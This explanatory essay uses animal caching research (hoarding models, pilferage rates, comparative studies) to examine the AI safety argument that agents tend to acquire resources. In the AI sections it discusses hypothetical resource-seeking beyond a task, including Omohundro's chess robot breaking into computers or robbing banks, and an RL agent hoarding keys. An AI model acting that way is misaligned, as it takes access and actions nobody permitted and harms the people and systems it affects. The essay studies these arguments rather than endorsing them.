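# What animal caching and foraging research suggests about resource acquisition in AI agents

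## What does it mean for an animal or an AI agent to acquire resources?

Acquiring resources means gaining and keeping things that will be useful later. For an animal, these are mostly food, body fat and access to places where food grows. For an AI system, they might be computing power, money, data or permissions on other people's machines. Burying a nut counts, unlike eating it on the spot, because the animal spends time and effort now to have food in January, and may never recover it.

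Two fields study resource acquisition, mostly separately. Behavioural ecology, the branch of biology that studies how an animal's behaviour affects its survival and reproduction, has models and decades of field data on which animals build up reserves and how much. AI safety research has a general argument, dating from 2007, that capable AI agents will tend to gather resources whatever goals their designers gave them. Experiments on trained agents have begun to test that argument only more recently. The animal data are relevant to it because many animals stop gathering food early or never start, even though their future is uncertain and more food would plainly be useful to them.

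### Food, fat and territory

The most familiar way for an animal to provide for the future is to store food and come back for it, which biologists call caching or hoarding. They classify hoarding by how the animal spreads its stores. A larder hoarder keeps everything in one or a few places and usually defends them. The North American red squirrel does this with spruce cones. *Seasonal, spatial, and maternal effects on gut microbiome in wild red squirrels* describes how the squirrels collect fresh cones from July to September, pile them in a heap called a midden at the centre of the territory, and eat from it all winter and at least into the next spring.

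A scatter hoarder spreads its food over many small places and guards none of them. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, uses a pouch under its tongue to carry pine seeds to its hiding places. Daw, Beheim and Wascher (2025), in *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids*, cite estimates that it stores between 20,000 and more than 100,000 seeds each autumn, and the bird depends heavily on them to get through the winter and to breed early. Other animals steal from both sorts of store, which biologists call pilferage. *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers* reports that scatter hoarders lose more to it, because the owner of a larder is usually there to defend it.

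Most hibernating mammals store energy as body fat instead of caching food. According to *Body Protein Sparing in Hibernators*, only a few species, mainly hamsters and chipmunks, store seeds and wake at intervals to eat them. The golden-mantled ground squirrel doubles its body mass and triples its fat mass in the five to seven weeks before hibernation, according to *The Torpid State*. Fat-storing species like it then fast through the winter. Neighbours can't steal fat as they can a cache, but the animal has to carry it everywhere.

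An animal can also secure food without storing it, by keeping others away from the source. A male broad-tailed hummingbird does this with a patch of flowers. *The behavior of Broad-tailed hummingbirds is altered by cycles of human activity* counted a patch as a feeding territory when the owner always returned to the same perch beside it, fed inside it, and chased intruders out. These criteria don't establish that the owner gets the nectar to itself. *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* treats exclusive use as an essential part of territorial behaviour and points out that few studies have measured it, so much of what the literature calls territory is inferred from counts of chases and the size of the patch.

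An animal can combine these methods. *Seed Removal Increased by Scramble Competition with an Invasive Species* reports that red squirrels in Arizona defend about 0.3 hectares around the midden, so the same animal stores food and keeps others off the ground where it gathered that food. An AI agent could likewise build up a balance in an account, lock other users out of a server, or do both, and the two would have different downsides.

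### Why a behaviour evolved and what sets it off

A black-capped chickadee, a small North American woodland bird, hides seeds in October for two quite different reasons. Chickadees that hid seeds left more descendants than those that did not, and the shortening of the days prompts the behavior.

Biologists call an explanation based on day length proximate and one based on descendants evolutionary, or "ultimate" in older texts. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, credits this distinction to the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the fuller version to the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who divided each kind of explanation into two parts. A complete proximate explanation describes the mechanism and how it develops in the individual, while a complete evolutionary explanation describes the trait's history and how variations in it affected fitness, or success in leaving offspring.

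An animal can have the mechanism without understanding its benefit. Mayr's example was a warbler that set off south from his porch in New Hampshire on the night of August 25. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* retells the case without needing to suppose that the warbler had the goal of reproducing, or any goal at all. Its ancestors migrated and bred successfully, and it inherited what Mayr called a genetic program.

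Hoarding seems to work in much the same way, at least in some birds. In *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, O’Hagan, Donley and colleagues (2025) review what triggers hoarding in the chickadee and tit family. Shorter days increase hoarding in black-capped chickadees. In mountain chickadees, an unpredictable food supply raises corticosterone, a stress hormone, and a moderate artificial rise in that hormone makes the birds hoard more. Their own experiment began by accident, in a training exercise for another study. They gave captive coal tits tiny pieces of peanut soaked in either water or bitter quinine. The seven birds in the analysis finished 71% of the plain pieces they picked up and only 22% of the bitter ones. Among the pieces they did not finish, they hid the bitter ones as readily as the plain ones, although one might expect them to drop a bitter nut and look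 for a better one. With larger pieces and six birds, a preference did appear, but the birds still hid 55% of the bitter nuts they collected, compared with 66% of the plain ones, even though plain nuts were available.

O'Hagan and colleagues call this hoarding compulsive and automatic, which may be a little strong given that they studied only a handful of caged birds. Three of the birds learned to tell bitter nuts by their colour and then never picked one up, so the compulsion seems to start only once a nut is in the beak. Storing even bitter nuts is a sensible rule because a bitter nut is better than nothing when food is scarce, though the bird does not have to work that out to follow it.

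### Goals and drives

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. A drive, in the ordinary psychological sense, is a standing motivation that does not depend on working out the benefit of acting each time. The coal tit with a bitter nut in its beak seems to be acting on a drive.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses plane tickets to illustrate an instrumental goal with no drive behind it. Everyone on a plane has a ticket, but this does not mean that they enjoy buying tickets or will buy another if someone offers one. They bought the ticket to get somewhere. The entry contrasts this with human curiosity. Information is useful for nearly everything, but people also value it apart from its uses because natural selection gave them a separate appetite for it.

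An agent that gathers resources purely as a means and an agent with a drive to gather them can behave alike for a long time, until circumstances change. The agent without the drive will stop when more resources no longer help, provided it notices. The agent with the drive will continue for as long as the trigger is present, and may fail to gather resources that would help if nothing has triggered the drive.

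### Instrumental convergence

The argument that AI agents would gather resources without being asked comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) lists several tendencies to expect in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including protecting themselves, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, names space, time, free energy and matter as resources, and observes that having more of them helps with almost any goal.

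Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computing power would make it play better, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so getting computing power and getting money become subgoals that nobody gave it. Its original goal puts no negative weight on theft, so it could break into computers or rob banks. It also has a reason to get resources early, because they are useful for longer and rivals cannot then take them.

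Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the word misleading. Bostrom (2012) remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. His term, instrumental convergence, is now the usual one. The thesis is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Bostrom pairs it with a second thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, an observer cannot infer a very intelligent agent's final goal from its intelligence, but may still be able to predict some of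 its instrumental goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis at the word "implying" into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, including resources, would help with most goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Hardly anyone disputes Goal Realization for resources in general, but Goal Pursuit does not follow from it, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The conclusion that worries people most, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, requires an even stronger claim about how far agents would go, since taking a salary and robbing a bank are both ways of pursuing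 money.

This objection shows that the argument needs a premise about what else the agent values. It does not show that AI agents will have values that restrain them, and Omohundro's chess robot has none by construction. Arbital's entry treats convergence as a claim about defaults: most goals that one could write down would favour taking more resources, and an agent that takes only what it needs is a special case that somebody has to build on purpose. (Several theorems try to establish claims of this kind mathematically, and a good deal depends on what they assume.)

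The two claims also differ because an action can be better than doing nothing without being the best one available. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. Arbital's entry makes this distinction. It says that an agent would use every joule of energy within reach if, for every plan it could follow, another plan used one more joule and had higher expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes by the agent's own standard, weighted by their probability). An agent whose goal is to make paperclips without limit meets this condition, but an agent with a bounded task and a penalty for side effects does not, and should take roughly the minimum.

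The condition is about what an agent gains from the next unit, minus what it uses up to get it. Bostrom's paper also considers this tradeoff. He argues that even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might acquire resources without end to keep checking that there are 32, as long as checking has no relevant drawback and the agent has nothing better to do. His broader argument for unlimited acquisition assumes mature technology that makes each further resource extremely easy to collect. He says agents without such technology may often find that more resources aren't worth the investment. The same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power, and a latecomer may find that everything within reach already has an owner. Every wild animal is in roughly that position, and so, for now, are AI agents that pay for computing time and work under someone else's rules.

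### How training shapes a learned agent

How a present-day agent was made matters because its behaviour comes from training and nobody wrote it by hand, although Omohundro said in his talk that he did not mind whether a system consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number called the reward. Over a very large number of repetitions, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. To make a language model, developers first train a neural network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. They then train it further on examples of good answers, and by reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code passes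 its tests. If they connect the model to tools such as a web browser and let it act repeatedly on the results, they have an agent. The developers choose the examples and rewards but do not install a goal directly, so the agent ends up with whatever dispositions the training happened to strengthen.

Those dispositions can include something close to hoarding. Thorstad describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to open chests with keys. It came to pursue keys as well as chests, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys in that game are useful only for opening chests, so an instrumental goal had apparently become a drive. Thorstad doubts that this tells us much about more capable systems, because the agent was very simple and any current language model can explain why collecting keys and leaving the chests shut would be a mistake. He put the question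 to GPT-4o, which answered sensibly. Its answer is some evidence of understanding, but weaker evidence of what a model would do in the middle of a long task, where its training may have rewarded habits that it would not endorse in conversation.

So training can in principle produce resource-seeking in two ways. An agent may seek more computing power because it understands that this would help. Or, as Arbital's entry notes, a system may happen to do better after it gets more computing power, and training may then strengthen whatever behaviour came before, whether or not the system understands the connection. The second way resembles how a coal tit got its rule about nuts, though the extent of the resemblance is disputed. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reject the current form of one argument that natural selection will give AI systems the instincts for dominance and accumulation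 found in evolved creatures.

Food is a clear example of a convergent resource, because no animal can pursue any goal for long without it. Nearly all animals also face times when food runs short, so by the reasoning that applies to the chess robot, nearly all of them should store it. Clark's nutcracker hides tens of thousands of seeds, but the western jackdaw, a member of the same family, seldom hides anything. If resources are always useful, why do many animals not accumulate them?

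## When does storing food pay?

Even where winters are long, a species might not store food, because neighbouring animals would eat too much of it. In 1978 the biologists Malte Andersson and John Krebs calculated how much others can take before storing stops being worthwhile, and most later models of hoarding either build on their result or look for exceptions to it.

### The owner and its neighbours

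The simplest form of the argument uses four quantities. Storing an item takes energy and time and exposes the animal to predators, which together reduce its chances of surviving and breeding by C. Recovering the item increases those chances by G. The owner recovers the item with probability p_o, which accounts for the owner forgetting the place or dying first. Each other member of the group finds the item with probability p_n.

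On average the owner gets back p_o G for each item, so it gains by storing if

p_o G > C.

Call this the break-even condition. It leaves out the neighbours, who may be gaining too. Suppose that m members of the group store one item each. A storer gets p_o G from its own item and p_n G from each of the other m − 1 items, and pays C. A neighbour that stores nothing gets p_n G from each of the m items and pays nothing. The difference between them is

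[p_o G + (m − 1) p_n G − C] − m p_n G = (p_o − p_n) G − C.

Storers therefore do better than non-storers in their own group only if

(p_o − p_n) G > C.

This freeloader condition is stricter than the break-even condition whenever neighbours find anything. It doesn't depend on m, the number of storers, so a freeloader's advantage is the same whether one animal in the group stores or nearly all do. Zwolak, Clement and colleagues (2021) summarise the 1978 result similarly in *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding*, saying that scatter hoarding can evolve when owners are substantially more likely than naive foragers to recover their caches.

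Suppose that in a group of five animals, food is worth five times what it costs to store (G = 5C) and owners recover 30% of their items. A storer then expects to get back 1.5C per item, a net gain of 0.5C. If each neighbour has a 5% chance of finding the item (p_n), each expects to gain 0.25C, which is less than the storer gains. If that chance is 12%, each neighbour expects to gain 0.6C, which is more than the storer's unchanged 0.5C. The storer and each neighbour gain the same amount when p_n is 10%.

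The recovery advantage, the owner's chance of finding an item divided by that of any one competitor, is 6 when neighbours find 5% of items and 2.5 when they find 12%. The advantage a storer needs depends on how much the food is worth. If the food were worth ten times its cost, C, instead of five, an advantage of 2.5 would be enough, because the storer would gain 2C per item and each neighbour 1.2C. A hard winter makes each seed worth more, so storing can be worthwhile even when neighbours steal a good deal.

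### How much do other animals steal?

Researchers have labelled food radioactively and looked for the label in birds' feathers to find out which birds ate whose caches. *The effect of dominance on food hoarding* (Brodin, Lundborg and Clark, 2001) cites such measurements for Siberian jays and for willow tits, close relatives of the chickadee. Owners found five to seven times as much of their own stored food as pilferers did. This could be because owners remember the hiding places, hoard in a private area or have a personal taste in hiding places. Rodents seem to have less of an advantage. According to Zwolak and colleagues, rodent owners in most studies are only two to four times more likely than a naive animal to find a cache. At the 5-to-1 return in the example, the birds would meet the freeloader condition, but many of the rodents would not.

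*Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior* (Vander Wall and Jenkins, 2003), a survey of the literature, reports that thieves often take 2–30% of caches per day. At 2% a day, half the store is gone in about five weeks, and at 30% a day, less than 3% is left after ten days. An animal that loses food at the higher rate can't be storing it for its own use in winter.

Some of the highest loss figures may result from how researchers supply the food. Brodin (1993), in *Low Rate of Loss of Willow Tit Caches*, calculates that 28–62% of artificially hidden seeds disappeared within 24 hours in experiments on marsh tits. Most such field studies used feeders, and tits hide most of the seeds from a feeder within 50 metres of it, so the caches are much denser than natural ones. In a forest south of Stockholm, Brodin instead put new seeds into 100 hiding places that willow tits had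 chosen and since emptied, and followed them for 126 days. The seeds disappeared at about 1.3% a day, a half-life of 60 days. Brodin also hid seeds at set distances from feeders and then compared the same spots with no feeder. Seeds near the feeders disappeared much faster.

The replacement seeds were easier to see than the birds' own had been, so Brodin guessed that the true rate of theft was perhaps 0.5% a day. After 100 days, a loss of 1.3% a day leaves about a quarter of the store, while a loss of 0.5% leaves about three fifths.

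Storing food can work even better when an animal defends its larder. *Intraspecific cache pilferage by larder-hoarding red squirrel* (2011) tracked marked spruce cones among North American red squirrels at Kluane in the Yukon. Only 14% of the squirrels stole, and stolen cones made up 0.3% of the cones in the larders. When the researchers removed the owners of some territories, younger squirrels with small stores seemed most likely to steal, so the owner's presence probably explains much of the low theft rate. Other studies have found more theft among red squirrels elsewhere.

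Scatter hoarders cannot guard their food, but they can hide it where thieves are less likely to look. In *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density of Eurasian Red Squirrels*, Rong, Yang and colleagues (2013) mapped caches in a Korean pine forest in north-eastern China. Squirrels left the lightest seeds, about 0.35 grams each, under the parent trees and carried seeds of about 0.54 grams at least 60 metres away. Caches were also sparser further from the trees. Carrying a seed further takes more effort, so squirrels that do this with heavy seeds behave as though they expect to lose seeds left near the tree.

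### Can storing spread without a recovery advantage?

If owners and neighbours are equally likely to find a cache, the left side of the freeloader condition is zero and a storer always does worse than a non-storer beside it. But Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, found that storers with no special ability to retrieve their food could spread through a population of non-storers, provided winters were very severe. The model was a game "against the field", in which an animal's success depends on what the rest of the population does, rather than on a single opponent.

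Vander Wall and Jenkins reached a similar conclusion from the high rates of theft. They thought sharing among relatives, which might do little harm to the owner's genetic success, could explain the theft in only a few cases, such as acorn woodpeckers and beavers. Most rodents, chickadees and tits are small solitary animals whose home ranges overlap. A thief of the same species also stores food, so the victim can steal from it later. Each animal acts in its own interest, but in effect they share their stores. Vander Wall and Jenkins argue that animals that steal without storing would not necessarily be able to take over such a system.

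A freeloader can do better than its neighbours and still do worse than if it had stored food itself. In the earlier group of five with p_n at 12%, if all five store one item, each gets 1.5C from its own item and 0.6C from each of the other four, less the cost of C, for a total of 2.9C. If one of them stops storing, it gets 2.4C, all of it stolen, and its four neighbours get 2.3C each. The freeloader is then 0.1C ahead of each neighbour but 0.5C worse off than when it stored.

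Whether natural selection favours that trade depends on which animals the offspring compete with. Freeloading spreads if they compete only with the offspring of the same five animals. But if they scatter across a forest of groups in which everyone stores and gets 2.9C, the freeloader's lineage does worse than average and freeloading dies out. Most real populations are presumably somewhere in between. The break-even condition matters more where young animals travel far, and the freeloader condition matters more where they stay close to home.

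The example also treats every seed as equally valuable, however much the group has already stored. But another seed is worth less to a well-fed group, which may be why storing did not take over completely in Smulders's model. Brodin and colleagues describe the model's outcome as a stable mixture of storers and thieves that store nothing. Small groups and separate feeding places within the group limit what the thieves can get. However, Brodin and colleagues doubt that hoarding without any recovery advantage is realistic.

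Evidence on whether thieves also store food is mixed. In *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers*, the researchers let Edward's long-tailed rats bury seeds in brick enclosures overnight, then removed the rats and let in one new animal from any of five local rodent species. Other long-tailed rats, which are scatter hoarders themselves, stole the most and buried more of what they stole than the other species did, which fits mutual pilferage well. But *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt's Voles* notes that some animals store nothing and live off others' stores. Mutual pilferage also implies that animals should put their effort into stealing rather than preventing theft. But Zwolak and colleagues point to a number of studies in which animals take costly precautions, and the Chinese squirrels with their heavy seeds look like another case. The eight squirrels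 that Rong and colleagues radio-tracked had home ranges that did not overlap, so they had little opportunity to rob one another.

Zwolak and colleagues found a different reason why storing might spread when owners are only slightly better than thieves at recovering their stores. Many trees produce a huge crop in some years and very little in between, which botanists call masting. In their model, based loosely on beech trees and yellow-necked mice, each mouse eats seeds up to a threshold and buries the rest. The researchers look for the threshold that no mutant with a different threshold can beat. Mice go hungry between the big crops, so few are left to steal when the next one arrives. Each survivor then finds more seeds than it can usefully turn into offspring that autumn, so it loses little by burying the surplus. The mice bury a larger share of their seeds when a larger share of all seed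 falls in mast years. A bigger recovery advantage also increases storing.

In this model, only 36% of mice live through any four-month period, so most of the mice that bury seeds in autumn never come back for them. Storing increases if more mice survive the autumn, because owners are more likely to be there to collect their seeds, but decreases if more survive the winter or summer, because there are more thieves around when the next big crop arrives.

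### Dominant and subordinate birds

So far every member of the group has had the same opportunities to steal. But in a winter flock of willow tits, a dominant bird can take a subordinate's food and the subordinate can't retaliate. Brodin and colleagues modelled a flock of two birds, each with its own part of the trees. The dominant bird can feed in both parts, while the subordinate can feed only in its own.

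A subordinate that stores h items has h_0 + h to find in winter, where h_0 is the food that would be there anyway. The cost of hoarding multiplies its chance of survival by e^(−kh), where k measures the danger and effort per item. If the owner has no recovery advantage, its fitness is proportional to

(h_0 + h) e^(−kh),

which is greatest when h = 1/k − h_0. With the values that Brodin and colleagues chose, 1/k is 40,000 and h_0 is 10,000, so the subordinate should store 30,000 items.

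The dominant bird's thefts do not appear in that formula because the model assumes that a thief takes the same fraction of the stored food and the natural food. Theft leaves the subordinate with less food however much it stores, but does not change the best h. So a subordinate that expects thieves should store the same amount as one that doesn't. Brodin and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on survival rising linearly with food, and it would probably not hold for a bird close to starvation.

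Whether the dominant bird should store food depends on whether it has a recovery advantage, meaning that it is more likely than other birds to find the food it stored. Without one, it should store nothing and live partly off the subordinate's stores. When Brodin and colleagues gave owners a 4-to-1 advantage, a little below what researchers had measured, the dominant bird's best store rose to about 22,900 items, compared with about 31,600 for the subordinate. They knew of no species in which high-ranking animals refrain from storing, and they took this as a sign that hoarders generally have a recovery advantage.

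The difference between the ranks should shrink when the birds can predict a harsh winter. With no natural food at all, the dominant bird should store almost as much as the subordinate, but it should stop storing once h_0 passes about 18,000 items. If a harsh winter comes as a surprise, the dominant bird will have stored too little and should spend more time stealing.

Brodin and Lundborg (2003), in *Rank-dependent hoarding effort in willow tits (Parus montanus)*, tested the main predictions in the field. Subordinates stored at a higher rate than dominants, and both stored more when conditions worsened, with dominants showing the larger proportional increase. The test supports the directions of these effects but not the model's quantities, which depend heavily on k. Nobody has measured k well. At the value in the model, storing 30,000 items would by itself kill about half the birds. If k were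 a hundred times smaller, a subordinate could bear the risk of storing more than three million items, but it would run out of time long before that.

### Do animals that recover more food do better?

These models assume that storing food improves survival and reproduction, but biologists have tested this less often than one would expect. Nilsson, Källander and Persson (1993) noted in *A prudent hoarder* that few studies had tried to measure how hoarding affects fitness. They used feather regrowth to estimate how well fed European nuthatches were. The birds retrieved food up to at least 98 days after storing it, and long-term hoarding improved their nutrition.

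*Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel* (1995) followed animals for longer. This species scatter-hoards, unlike the North American red squirrel, which keeps a midden. Squirrels that recovered many buried seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season than those that recovered few. Those that spent more time recovering food also lived longer, and the females tended to wean more young over their lifetimes. Time spent recovering food had no significant effect on whether a female produced a spring litter, so the benefit may come mostly from surviving to breed again.

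This is good evidence that stored food is useful, though it is only a correlation. A squirrel with many productive trees in its home range may bury more, recover more and live longer for reasons that have little to do with burying. The study also compared squirrels that recovered a lot of food with squirrels that recovered a little. That comparison is relevant to the break-even condition, but it can't show how either group would fare against a neighbour that stored nothing and stole.

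### When is it better not to store?

An animal can also store surplus food as body fat, which neighbours can't steal. In 1990, McNamara, Houston and Krebs published the first model of how a small bird manages both fat and caches from hour to hour. Fat makes a bird heavier and perhaps easier for predators to catch, so in their model a bird with caches stays light early in the day and fattens quickly before dusk by eating its caches. They assumed that the bird could retrieve everything within half an hour and that thieves would take whatever it left overnight.

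*A dynamic model of short-term energy management* (Pravosudov and Lucas, 2001) replaced those assumptions with slower retrieval and loss. The model's birds gained fat through the morning whether or not they stored food, which is closer to what field workers have seen in willow tits. But birds that stored food still carried less fat than birds that did not, because caches partly replaced it.

In each 20-minute stretch of a seven-hour winter day, a bird in this model can eat the food it finds, hide it, retrieve earlier caches or rest. For every combination of body fat and cached food, Pravosudov and Lucas calculated which choice gives the bird the best chance of surviving the winter. They then changed the conditions one at a time.

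| What changes | Setting | Items in store |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in food found | None | 0.1 |
| | Baseline | 30 |
| | Twice baseline | 47 |
| Average food found | 25% above baseline | 6 |
| | 12.5% below baseline | 93 |
| | 25% below baseline | 11 |
| Time for half the caches to disappear | 20 days (baseline) | 30 |
| | 5 days | 18 |
| | 2.5 days | 0 |

When the food supply is perfectly steady, birds store practically nothing, and those that can store survive no better than those that can't. Birds that find more food also keep fewer caches. In the dominance model, too, the subordinate should stop storing once natural food exceeds 1/k, or 40,000 items. A secure supply makes G small in the break-even condition, so storing may not be worthwhile even for an owner that recovers everything.

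Birds store more when food is scarce, but only up to a point. When they find 12.5% less food than at baseline, they store three times as much, but at 25% less the store collapses. At that level, about 19% of the birds die each day, and the survivors need to eat nearly everything they find.

The half-life in the table applies to spoilage as well as theft, because the owner loses the food either way, although only theft feeds a rival. Pravosudov and Lucas count spoilage, theft and forgetting together as losses. In their model, food that loses half its value in 2.5 days is not worth hiding, however easily the bird could find it again.

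A half-life of 2.5 days means losing about 24% a day, which is less than the marsh tit experiments found. Marsh tits store food anyway. They retrieve most of it within two days, which may be soon enough to make storing worthwhile, and Brodin's work suggests that the losses near feeders were unusually high. The position of the cut-off also depends on the penalties and rewards that Pravosudov and Lucas assumed, so it is less reliable than the finding that a cut-off exists.

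Below the cut-off, more theft can lead a bird to store more food. Carolina chickadees in an aviary hid more seeds, and a higher proportion of the seeds they found, when experimenters removed their caches than when the experimenters left the caches alone. The aviary may have been too artificial to be a fair test, but *A reevaluation of the logic of pilferage effects* (Lucas, Pravosudov and Zielinski, 2001) showed that such a response can make sense. In its model, a bird that suffers light theft makes up the loss by storing more. This leaves less time to rest in a place safe from predators, and beyond a certain rate of theft the rest is worth more than the extra caches. Storing therefore peaks at intermediate rates of theft. If the bird has no safe place to rest, the peak disappears, and the bird should store less with every increase in theft.

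## Which species store food, and which do not?

Willow tits and great tits both spend the winter in northern Sweden. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* (Brodin, 2025) reports that a willow tit may store 50,000 food items in a year, while a great tit stores none. A long winter with little food is therefore not enough to make a species store. To find out what else matters, biologists compare many species and look for traits that correlate with storing.

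### Tits that store and tits that don't

Tits that store food stay in one place all winter, in flocks of two to eight birds that hold a large territory and keep out others of their species. A bird that left during the winter would lose access to the food it hid in autumn. Great tits and blue tits, the best-known species that don't store food, roam over a much larger area in loose flocks and eat almost anything. In some places, great tits drum on beehives in freezing weather until the bees walk out. In the northern forests, they move to the nearest house with a bird feeder in very cold weather.

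This contrast involves only a few species. Štorchová, Landová and Frynta (2010) reviewed the ecology of the tit family in *Why some tits store food and others do not* and tested which traits were associated with storing. Living in North America and belonging to the genus *Poecile*, which includes the chickadees and the willow tit, predicted storing better than any ecological trait, but ecology still mattered. The *Poecile* species that store live in mixed or coniferous woods where food is plentiful for part of the year, while species that don't store tend to prefer woodland edges and open country, where they can find other food. Storing was also associated with living in groups and holding territories outside the breeding season.

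A shared genus suggests that living species inherited food storing from a common ancestor, though it doesn't explain why they store food. The pattern by continent may also reflect ancestry. Great tits and blue tits don't occur in North America, and every North American species listed in *Food Storing in the Paridae* (Sherry, 1989) stores food. Storing may have started or stopped only a few times in the family, even though it has dozens of species.

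### Allowing for shared ancestry

Suppose that ten forest species all store food and that none of ten grassland species do. If the twenty species were independent, the odds against such a perfect match arising by chance would be about 185,000 to 1. But if the ten forest species descend from one forest ancestor that stored food, and the ten grassland species from one grassland ancestor that did not, the match may be a single coincidence.

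Comparative studies account for shared ancestry by adding a family tree to the statistics. An ordinary regression treats each species' deviation from the predicted value as independent, while a phylogenetic regression treats the deviations of close relatives as correlated. In the simplest version, the expected correlation between two species is the fraction of the tree's history that they share. If the tree goes back 20 million years and two species separated 2 million years ago, the correlation is 0.9, so the second species adds little information. Two species that separated at the root of the tree count as independent.

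Researchers can also use the tree to estimate whether extinct ancestors stored food. They estimate how often lineages switch between storing and not storing, then work out which ancestral behaviour would make the behaviour of the living species most probable.

Neither method can fully separate ancestry from ecology. If a bird species moved into conifer forest, began storing seeds because of the move, and left twenty descendant species that still live there and store seeds, the regression will still attribute much of the storing to ancestry, because the data contain only one such move.

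### What kind of hoarder?

In the largest comparison of how crows, jays and their relatives store food, Daw and colleagues looked for records on 128 species and also surveyed people who keep or watch the birds. They classed 21 species as specialists, which store durable food such as seeds when it is briefly abundant and retrieve it much later. Another 34 were generalists, which store many kinds of food for short periods throughout the year. Five more stored food in a way the records did not make clear, and only three never or rarely stored any. They found no records for the other 65.

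Three species are too few for a statistical comparison, so the regression compared specialists with generalists across 50 species. Specialists tended to be smaller and to live further from the equator. Daw and colleagues suggest that small birds need more food for their weight, so a shortage hurts them more and a long-term store helps them more. Both effects are uncertain because their 95% intervals only just exclude zero (−1.59 to −0.03 for latitude and 0.01 to 0.59 for body mass).

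Breeding system, diet, habitat breadth and the number of climates a species lives in did not predict the type. This surprised Daw and colleagues, who expected birds that breed in groups to face more competition for food and to store differently. However, their data provided almost no information about these factors, which may still matter a good deal. Their Bayesian model started with an assumed range for each effect and used the data to narrow it. The starting range was about −1.4 to 1.4, if the 0.5 they give for its spread is a variance. The final range for breeding system was −1.45 to 1.32, and the ranges for diet, habitat and climate were about as wide.

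Researchers who study rodents mostly ask whether a species scatters its food or keeps a larder. Wang (2023), in *Disentangling the relative contributions of variables determining the divergence of hoarding strategies*, re-analysed a worldwide dataset of 183 seed-hoarding species, using only the 109 with a clear strategy. Scatter hoarding had evolved from larder hoarding several times in this group. Wang put six variables into a phylogenetic regression, removed them one at a time and measured how much explanatory power the model lost. Wang also tested each variable by itself.

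| Variable | Variation explained by itself | Lost when removed from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ancestry | 49.0% | 19.6% |
| Diet (seeds only or omnivorous) | 26.1% | 17.4% |
| Brain size relative to body size | 25.1% | 18.6% |
| Body mass | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Brain mass | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Distance from the equator | 2.7% | −2.7% |

Ancestry alone explains about half of the variation, but much of that is because related rodents have similar diets and relative brain sizes. Once the model includes these traits, ancestry explains about as much as each of them. Omnivores and species with large brains for their size are more likely to scatter their food. The team that compiled the dataset had also found that scatter hoarding is more common at lower latitudes, but in Wang's analysis latitude explains almost nothing. The full model fits slightly better without it.

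Mahoney and Pasch (2024), in *Evolutionary lability of food caching behaviour in mammals*, widened the comparison beyond rodents. They too concluded that larder hoarding came first. Species with larger brains were more likely to scatter their food, while species in colder climates and denser populations were more likely to keep larders. These patterns changed within smaller groups, so the averages for all mammals may be a poor guide to any one group. Among ground squirrels and their close relatives, scatter hoarders had larger brains and lived at lower densities. Among tree squirrels, scatter hoarding was associated with warmer climates but not with brain size.

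Mahoney and Pasch also used a 25-year record of red squirrels on Mount Graham in Arizona. Shared ancestry is much less of a problem here because all the animals belong to one population. *Squirreling it away* (Lopez 2024) reports that the squirrels stored less in their larders in years when the population was small, while mean annual temperature made no detectable difference. Pasch suggests that a squirrel that sees or hears others hurries to collect cones before they do, and that it may also be making up for theft. Red squirrels in the Yukon population stole very little from one another's larders, so competition for uncollected cones may matter more than theft.

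Other explanations are possible. A good cone crop could increase the number of squirrels and give each of them more to store. Mean annual temperature is also a crude measure of winter, since it doesn't show how long the snow lay or how many cones the trees produced.

### Living without a store

According to *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt's Voles*, animals that don't hoard can migrate, hibernate, live off body fat or steal from hoarders when food runs short. Great tits, which don't hoard, cope by eating a broad diet.

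Many species use more than one of these methods. Clark's nutcrackers and pinyon jays are among the most dependent on stored seeds, but when their trees produce few, they leave their breeding ranges or don't breed that year. Other species store food and also have a broad diet. The black-capped chickadee, for example, eats bees, roosting bats and dead fish. Its close relatives in Europe, the willow and marsh tits, store food in the same way, but Brodin describes them as cautious birds with fairly uniform habits. He thinks they may differ from the chickadee because North America has no great tits to dominate gardens and parks. If so, a species' alternatives to storing depend partly on which competitors live nearby.

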